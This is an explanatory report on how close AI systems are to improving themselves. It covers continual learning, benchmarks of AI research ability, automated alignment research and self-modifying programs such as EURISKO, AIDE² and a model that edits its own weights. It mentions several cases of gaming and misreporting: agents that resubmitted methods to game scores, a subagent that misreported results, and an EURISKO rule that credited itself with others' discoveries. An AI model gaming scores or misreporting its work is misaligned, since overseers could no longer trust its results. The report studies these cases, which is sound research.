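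The 99.9% is a fair result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, objects to harnesses made for it but accepts general settings that any customer can use. His objection is reasonable, because a hand-built harness once took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The 99.9% shows that a model that can keep its own reasoning now learns small unfamiliar games in about as many moves as people do, or fewer. At its maximum setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

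The result does not show a jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because that score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the fair comparison is with 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain. The result is also weak evidence about open-ended work, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. For an intelligence explosion, the more serious limit is that all this learning happens in context. Astra's weights don't change during the games, and the score doesn't depend on whether playing one game helps with the next.

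### Writing new knowledge into the weights

The obvious way to make such learning last is to keep training the model after release. But a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so a change made for one purpose affects the rest. A model with two weights, whose output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, is enough to show this.

1. The first task is to answer 2 for the input (1, 1). Weights of (1, 1) do this.
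2. The second task is to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Since $x_2$ is zero, training on this task changes only $w_1$, which rises to 3.
3. The model now gets the second task right, but its answer to the first has become 4.

Weights of (3, −1) would have got both tasks right, but nothing in the training on the second task pushed the model towards them. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting, and *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) traces the idea to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. The damage is proportional to how far an update moves the model. Making networks larger doesn't seem to prevent it, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites research that found worse forgetting as language models grew.

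The usual remedy is rehearsal, or mixing old examples in with the new ones. In the toy model, that would lead the weights to (3, −1). Other methods restrict how much an update can change, or train the model on new material while pulling it towards its own earlier answers. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, including some of these, on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It took the model through tool use, finance and biology in turn, with 500 training examples for each. A method that rewrote the model's instructions and left its weights alone raised accuracy in finance by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only one method, which pulled the model towards its earlier answers, finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

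That pull was a drawback in a second experiment, where the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The methods that were best at preserving knowledge did poorly at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning did better at this but was sensitive to errors in the reward. An AI researcher needs to both retain knowledge and update it, since the best training recipe may be out of date within a month even though the mathematics behind it still holds.

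SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues describe in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), has the model itself decide how to train on something new:

1. The model reads some new material, such as a passage of text.
2. It writes a "self-edit", which consists of training examples based on the material and, in some tasks, settings for the training run.
3. The system trains the model on the self-edit, which changes its weights.
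4. It tests the changed model on a task related to the material, and the result becomes a reward.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write self-edits that earn high rewards.

So the model learns how to teach itself, which is a small and narrow example of a system whose improvements make it better at improving itself further. SEAL's self-edits can only supply data and settings to a fixed training procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. Each reward also requires a training run and a test with known answers. The reward depends only on the current task, so it doesn't discourage the model from forgetting earlier ones.

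Later work supports the idea that rewriting new material helps a model absorb it. When researchers trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts in sequence, varied examples did more than strict repetition to help the models use a fact in new questions. Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses a second language model to turn new events into articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers. Inc. Russia reports that in tests on invented events, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly after this training, against 63.32% with one of the best alternatives, and Gemma 3 answered 79.07% against 53.73%. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, for which an ordinary database search still did better. The researchers haven't yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

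*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes changing the network instead of the training material. It treats a network as a set of nested learning processes that update at different rates. Fast components can take in recent events while slow ones keep older knowledge, and there is a range of speeds instead of a simple split between short-term and long-term memory. The researchers report that Hope, an architecture built this way, improves learning over time and reasoning over long texts. They attribute forgetting to limited capacity, which forces a network to drop old information to make room for new. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two-weight model above had room for both tasks and still forgot one.

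Companies might not update released models every day even if forgetting were solved. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of such updates is losing certification, because the benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to the old weights. A company that uses a model only for its own research has fewer approvals to lose, so lasting updates may well appear first in models of this kind.

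### Learning on the job

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are known for the objection that models don't learn on the job as people do. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but hard to replace after six months, having learned how the organisation works and which mistakes to avoid. A model with fixed weights starts its hundredth day with much the same knowledge as it had on its first. If AI research depends on this kind of experience, much of which nobody writes down, many such models might complete a lot of tasks without ever becoming good researchers.

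One reply is that a company doesn't need its model to learn on the job if it can replace the model often enough. GPT-5.6 came about three months after GPT-5.5. Developers can train each new model on records of what the last one did, so that every copy gets the lessons at once, which isn't possible with human workers. Between releases, models can use saved notes. This reply is fairly strong for the self-improvement loop, because a round often ends with a new model anyway. But a round then can't be shorter than the time between releases, and retraining passes on only the lessons that developers can turn into useful training data.

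The evidence for notes is weaker. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related tasks in six fields. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and earns more for using fewer queries. An agent that learns the naming conventions early should need fewer queries later, at least until the database changes halfway through. To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system both with its earlier experience and without it:

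$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

An agent that scores 50 without experience and 60 with it, where the maximum is 90, has a gain of 25%, which is about the best any system achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% when it kept the whole history in its context, but only 18.2% when it kept its own notes. A system built specially to maintain a playbook of lessons gained 8.6%, at the highest cost. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. These results date from June and the models are older than Opus 5 and Astra, so the current figures may be considerably higher.

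A version of this measurement could decide the dispute if it ran for months on real research projects and included people. Researchers would give the same sequence of tasks to people new to the project, an agent that starts afresh each time, one that keeps notes, and one retrained on records of the earlier tasks. The substitutes work if the agent with notes or the retrained one gains as much from experience as the newcomers do, but the objection is right if the people keep improving after the agents have levelled off. Parts of this design already exist. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) compares agents with no prior experience, with experience in context and with saved skills on 100 harder follow-up tasks, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents reuse experience in professional work.

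## Solving research problems in AI

An agent that remembers its past projects still has to find the next improvement, which usually takes a whole research project. Agents are now very good at some parts of such a project and poor at others.

### The steps of a research project

Suppose a team wants to train language models more cheaply. Its project might go like this:

| Step | Example | How to check it |
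|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Does the order in which a model sees its training examples matter? | No test exists. Other researchers may or may not find the answer useful, years later |
| Form a hypothesis | Models that see easy examples first need 20% less training | An experiment, lasting hours or weeks |
| Write the code | A program that sorts examples by difficulty | Automatic tests, within minutes |
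| Run the experiments | Train ten models on sorted examples and ten on shuffled ones | Logs show whether the runs finished and how the models scored |
| Judge the result | Sorting saves 8% on a small model | Repeat runs show whether the 8% is noise, but not whether it would hold for a large model |
| Change course | Refine the sorting, or drop the idea | Hardly any, since nobody sees where the other choice would have led |

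Code and experiments are easy to check, while choosing a question and changing course depend almost entirely on judgement. Easy checks let an agent succeed even when most of its ideas are bad. If each idea independently has a 2% chance of working, an agent that can test 150 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 2% for an agent that has to pick one without testing.

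### Tests that a program can score

Most tests of AI research ability cover the steps that are cheap to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list more than twenty such tests and experiments. Three older benchmarks still come up often:

- MLE-bench enters agents in 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and compares them with the human entrants. In 2024 the best agent reached at least bronze-medal level in about 17% of them.
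- RE-Bench gives seven engineering problems from machine-learning research to agents and human experts, with the same time limits. In 2024 the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.
- PaperBench asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers from scratch. In early 2025 the best agent scored 21%.

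These scores come from models that are long out of date. Kirgis and colleagues report that current models can reproduce published research far better than models could two years ago.

Anthropic has repeatedly given Claude the task of speeding up code that trains a small language model. Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The starting code must have been quite inefficient to allow a 52-fold speed-up, and a company can't expect similar gains from training code that its engineers have spent years tuning. The improvement is still good evidence that the models have become much better at this kind of work.

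OpenAI combines several tasks into an internal "RSI Index", named after recursive self-improvement. They include finding faults in research systems, speeding up kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips), running experiments and improving another model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the index and four component scores, here for GPT-5.5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Terra, a cheaper model from the same family as Sol:

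| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | 50% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | 29.3% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

The plain average of the four components is about 30% for GPT-5.5 and 47% for Sol, so OpenAI must weight them unequally or include something else. It has not published the full tasks, the weights or the formula. The 57.9% is therefore neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close recursive self-improvement is, as 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the same day, places all the GPT-5.6 models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR (2026) had judged in June that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D.

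OpenAI also reported that one of its researchers gave Sol a short prompt asking it to post-train Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. (Post-training is the later training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour.) It said Sol found suitable settings, chose the chips, launched the run and checked that it was working. But an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* adds a correction from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, that Sol had adapted most of the settings from its own post-training. Liu thought the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. This saving is useful, but nearly all of it came from writing code and running experiments, because people had already worked out how to train such a model.

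Agents do worse when they have to work out more of the training themselves. *PostTrainBench* gives them a fixed amount of time to post-train small models. In early 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers. But on calling software functions correctly, a narrow skill with a clear score, an agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for the official version.

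The most recent results come from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks contributed by about 60 AI researchers. An agent's score is the share it closes of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 remaining points, or 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of 13 models in December 2026, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. On pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

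These figures probably understate the agents' ability, because the top score on some tasks is unattainable. For example, it can be zero loss, which would mean that a model makes no prediction errors. No amount of training can get a language model to zero loss, because the next word of a text isn't always predictable.

### Two open questions and six days

To test judgement as well, Kirgis and colleagues devised what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

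Earlier projects had sent AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, and a few were accepted. But reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

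The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by treating traits as directions in its weights. The other was how to build a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector had to raise an alarm when new data made a model less accurate, and ignore harmless changes in the data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, further credits for chips, its own computer and access to the open web.

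The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, so the engineering wasn't the problem. The researchers stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, supply things like credentials, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. This surprised their colleagues. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and both papers' authors recognised some of their own early ideas in them.

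The agents struggled once those first ideas ran into problems. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours based on small artificial tests, and spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but he called its general conclusion "a huge leap".

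Each agent could send its drafts to another AI that saw only the paper itself. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and treated serious flaws much like minor ones. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also lost track of explicit instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

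However, they did not cheat. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five times a subagent (a helper it had started) misreported a result.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report instead that they had nothing worth publishing. The original researchers had months and far more computing power, but more time would probably not have helped the agents, because they left so much of their budget unused.

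A rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, went wrong in a different way. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper was no better overall, though it used real data, while the first agent had relied mostly on artificial data. Both models are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so these results don't show what the best agents could do by the end of 2026.

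### Ten failures and a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8 looks like a much better researcher in a study from August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used it to run agents that search for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. They chose ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each one in parallel, for up to 48 hours:

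1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It proposes a new method and writes a short paper describing it, before seeing any result.
3. Another AI reads the code and blocks shortcuts such as training on the test questions.
4. The method trains a small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the result goes on the leaderboard.

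As in RSI Bench, the score on each benchmark is the share of the remaining gap that the method closes. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the mean is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.1}$, or 20%. If the shares are 50% and 0%, the mean is zero, so an agent gets nothing for improving one benchmark but not the other.

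For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

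The comparison between people and agents wasn't fair, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it was. The people got one attempt and never saw a result, while each agent figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores and so includes some luck. In a more informative comparison, 30 new runs each started from one human idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the starting point probably doesn't matter much when an agent can test 150 methods.

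The closest thing to self-improvement in the study was an experiment on a version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tried more than 50 sets of training data on it in about 60 hours. The best set, with only around 2,400 examples, brought the Opus model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The audit covers only the ten behaviours and doesn't measure what else the training changed.

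Even these agents sometimes tried to game the score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance.

The same model thus failed at one kind of research and did well at another within a few weeks. People had chosen the question in both studies. In the August study an experiment took half an hour and a program judged the result, but in the shadow evaluations the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and whether they were getting closer to one. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that both people and agents can overlook errors in such research, so a whole programme of work could look convincing and still be wrong.

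### What mathematics shows

Mathematics is a useful comparison because it demands invention but allows strict checks. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% on the current version of the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the test has almost no room left to measure improvement. However, the answers to these problems were already known when they were added to the test.

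Solving the open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős goes further than solving problems whose answers are already known. In October 2025, OpenAI employees wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. It had found existing solutions in papers that the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems had not known about. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and a theorem-proving system called Aristotle did solve one of the open problems, and a computer checked the proof.

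So AI can find things that nobody knew, but this doesn't show that it could have picked the problems. Erdős had already supplied interesting questions, and a proof checker can confirm that every step is valid, but not that a theorem is new or worth proving. Most claims in AI research can't be proved. For example, a researcher who thinks that training should start with easy examples can only collect evidence and decide when there is enough.

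Still, the mathematical results are hard to reconcile with one reading of the shadow evaluations, that models are simply uncreative or unable to backtrack, because finding a difficult proof involves abandoning some approaches. Perhaps models change course quite well when they can see that an approach has failed, but badly when failure is a matter of opinion.

### Whether success carries over

Many AI researchers expect AI's skill at checkable work to extend to work that is harder to check. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a progression from coding to autonomous research. One of them, at a leading AI company, said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. Academics were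 more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at AI companies.

One reason to expect this is that developers can turn some judgements into checkable problems. They could ask a model which of two experiments will work, run both, and reward the model if it is right. A model trained this way might get better at choosing experiments, at least where results come quickly. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

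AI reviewers could perhaps provide another training signal, since they rejected the same two papers as the human experts. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts, so the test doesn't show whether AI reviewers can recognise good work.

Agents can also do badly when the result is easy to measure. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. An agent can use a score to pick the best of its ideas, but that doesn't help if none of them is close to what is needed.

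The August study fits this explanation. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one known technique, though this may be partly habit. For two of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject methods that weren't novel enough. The winning methods still scored at least as well as before on the benchmarks the agents were optimising for, but on the behavioural audit one did much better and the other did worse.

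Agents in a larger experiment showed a similar preference for familiar ideas. Between August and November 2026, nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human preprints. The agents' papers scored higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) but slightly lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). People had set the general directions, and the agents often chose small variations on existing tests. The rigour scores are somewhat doubtful because they came from AI judges, whereas human experts in the shadow evaluations found the choice of experiments poor.

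Real work at AI companies doesn't divide neatly into what can be checked and what can't. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 58% success rate for analytical work. One might have expected the opposite, since code is generally easier to test than an analysis. The coding tasks may have been harder. Mistakes in an analysis may also be easier to miss, in which case the 58% is too high.

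The best evidence that agents are starting to contribute ideas comes from the same OpenAI report. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes whom the company's researchers credited for the ideas behind two models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers attributed every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a few employees, some of whom also complained that agents lack "research taste". But the change took only about two months, and one researcher had no confidence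 that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

An intelligence explosion may not require agents with good research taste. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly raising scores, the August study is the better indication of what is coming. Otherwise, much depends on whether skills carry over. This includes the tentative extrapolations Chan and colleagues mention, in which AI automates months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028.

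Optimists and sceptics both expect higher scores on checkable tests, so those scores won't settle their disagreement. A series of acceptances in shadow evaluations would be much more informative, because sceptics don't expect that any time soon. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5.

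## Programs that modify themselves

Some programs improve themselves by changing their own rules, code or weights. They differ in how much of themselves they can change and in how they select which changes to keep.

### EURISKO and the limits of search

Around 1980, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a design does well, try a more extreme version". Some of its heuristics applied to other heuristics, so it could write, change and rate its own rules. 虎嗅网 recounts how EURISKO prepared for a national tournament in Traveller TCS, a space-battle game, by designing fleets, simulating battles and learning from the defeats. It won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat sifted its results as it worked, and later estimated his own share of the victory at about 60%.

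EURISKO rated each heuristic by how useful it had been. One rose almost to the top rating without discovering anything, because it added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something.

EURISKO and its predecessor AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts, both started well and then stalled. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, attributes this to the growing number of possibilities they had to search, because everything such a program builds gives it more parts to combine. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 300 million possible rules of five symbols but about 10<sup>17</sup> of ten. Unless good rules multiply just as fast, the same amount of searching finds fewer of them. Lenat and John Seely Brown wrote in 1983 that AM had also benefited from its programming language, in which a small change to a short mathematical definition often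 gave another sensible one, but that this stopped working once the definitions grew long.

### Proof of benefit and improvement without limit

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from the 2000s, changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. The program contains a formal description of its code, its computer, its surroundings and its goal. While it runs, one part searches for a proof that some rewrite would lead to a higher expected score than carrying on without it. When that part finds a proof, the program makes the rewrite, which may also alter the part that searches for proofs.

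Requiring a proof that a change will help rules out changes that only seem to help, provided that the formal description is correct. But such proofs are generally impractical, as Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. For example, an agent might replace the full record of its past experiments with a summary. Nobody knows how to prove that this would help, because it depends on how a language model responds to the shorter text, but anyone can test it.

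Hall asked more generally whether there is a level of learning ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He called this "universality", by analogy with computers that can run any program. Building an AI as clever as a person wouldn't answer the question, because that AI might be able to build its equal but nothing better.

Hall had several reasons to doubt that such a level exists. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. Fast learners rely on strong built-in assumptions, which restrict what they can learn. And every self-improving program up to then had stopped improving. But evolution's search grew as AM's did, and it didn't stop at single-celled life. Science as a whole also has no visible limit, even though each scientist does. Hall found this last argument the most convincing, and concluded that a community of AIs at the level of research scientists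 could improve without limit.

The argument from science is suggestive, but the number of scientists has grown, and they have had a physical world to experiment on. It's less clear that a group of programs editing one another would keep improving. Hall expected a slow takeoff, partly because he thought the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That reason mostly no longer holds, because programming is now one of the things AI does best.

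### Propose, test, keep, repeat

Modern systems replace the proof with a test:

1. A language model reads the current program, usually with a record of earlier attempts, and proposes a change.
2. The loop runs the changed program on a set of tasks and scores it.
3. If the score is good enough, the loop keeps the new version.
4. The next proposal starts from a version that the loop has kept.

Language models ease the problem that stopped EURISKO, because most of the changes they propose are ones a programmer might try. The four systems below all use roughly the same method, in which a language model proposes changes and tests check them, although tests, unlike proofs, can be wrong.

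| System | What the loop changes | What decides whether a change stays | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Programs for outside tasks, including code used to train AI models | Scoring programs that people supply | The scoring programs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The code of a coding agent | Results on coding tasks | The language model inside the agent |
| AIDE² (2026) | The code of a research agent | Hidden scores on AI research tasks | The language models and the agent that proposes the changes |
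| Self-Rewriting (2026) | The weights of a language model | The model's own tests, plus a check on reserved problems | The copy of the model that does the editing |

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses Gemini models to write and rewrite programs. In 2025 it sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut the training time by about 1%. It therefore helped build the kind of model it runs on, although it didn't edit itself. A 1% saving is valuable to a company that trains very large models, but it hardly changes how soon the next model arrives.

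In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents instead of only the best one, since a version that scores a little worse may have better descendants. The design relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at software in general also gets better at rewriting itself. In 2025, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% while its underlying language model stayed the same. In a newer comparison on the harder SWE-bench Pro, which Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in November 2026, the initial agent scored 60.0% and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%.

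### Eight days of AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI built AIDE² to improve an agent's ability to do research. An inner agent does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target, and an outer agent rewrites the inner one. Each version of the inner agent gets the same amount of money per task and has access only to a public score. The outer loop grades each version on private data hidden from the inner agent, so a higher grade should mean that the version uses the same budget better.

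The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

The rewrites addressed problems that human engineers also face. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one maintains several strategies and regularly tries a new one on the current best solution. The final agent also reads short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter on the benchmarks. One rewrite fixed a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. Another added a rule to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it, they found that it had never changed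 which solution the agent chose.

Seven improvements are less impressive than they sound. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out what would happen if none of the proposals were any good. If all the scores differ only by independent noise, the first proposal has a 1/2 chance of beating the original, the second a 1/3 chance of beating everything before it, and so on:

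$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

So a useless loop would still accept about four of 99 proposals, and it would accept seven or more about one time in nine. Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection, on which the final agent did at least as well as the engineers' agent. One of these, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks.

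During those eight days, however, the engineers' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed every change. The agents it improved ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash and didn't rewrite themselves. The main run therefore shows that one research agent can improve another of much the same design. It would take a separate test to show whether the improved agent is also better at making improvements.

### A model that edits its own weights

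*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Rewriting, a method in which a model reads and overwrites its own weights with short programs. A 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was given its graded answers to practice math problems, and could test an edit by answering the same problems with and without it. Unlike SEAL, which trains a model on material that the model has written, Self-Rewriting involves no training.

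In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers had run out of space before they were finished, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction $u$ along which they differed. It then changed two weight matrices in an early layer:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This edit reduces the matrix's output along $u$ by 5% and leaves everything else unchanged. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. A later edit, which raised one setting in every layer of a certain type, gained 6.6 points.

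That gain came from the last of eight sessions in which the researchers' software checked each edit on reserved problems before the model could submit it. The model submitted edits in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. Fan and colleagues show accuracy rising across the eight sessions, but this isn't evidence of compounding, because the unedited model made every edit and started from its original weights each time. The edits seem to help mainly by getting the model to stop and answer, which is useful but adds no new mathematical knowledge.

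In a repair experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, after which the damaged copy solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt. It found the right matrix, capped the extreme values and raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. It also capped values in 19 undamaged matrices, and without those changes the repair would have reached 55.0%.

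Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion one broke itself in every test and withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. If the ability grows with size, much larger models may be far better at this, but the evidence for that trend comes from four models and very few sessions.

### Whether the improved system is a better improver

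None of these results shows that an improved system makes the next improvement faster. There is a direct way to find out. Give the original system and the improved one the same budget to improve a third system, and compare the results on tasks that neither used along the way. If $g(S, I)$ is the gain that improver $I$ achieves when it starts from system $S$, the improved version $I_1$ passes when

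$$g(S, I_1) > g(S, I_0)$$

where $I_0$ is the original. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. Srikanth and colleagues call it an ignition test.

Faster gains in a self-improvement loop don't by themselves show that the agent is getting better at making improvements. If an agent raises its own score from 40 to 50 in the first round and from 50 to 65 in the second, it may have become a better improver, or the version that scored 50 may have been easier to improve. Researchers can test this by having the original agent work on that version too. If it also reaches 65, the larger gain didn't come from a better improver. Slowing gains can also mislead, because gains shrink near a benchmark's maximum even if the improver is getting better.

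*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that the old system must have contributed to making the new one. Otherwise a system that outside engineers upgraded could qualify.

Very few researchers have tested whether a new improver does better than the old one under equal conditions. Chen and colleagues searched for papers on recursive self-improvement up to October 2026 and found 90 that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver. Nearly all of those reported some comparison, but only four started the old and new improvers from the same system with the same budget. The new improver did better in three of the four, and the other result was mixed.

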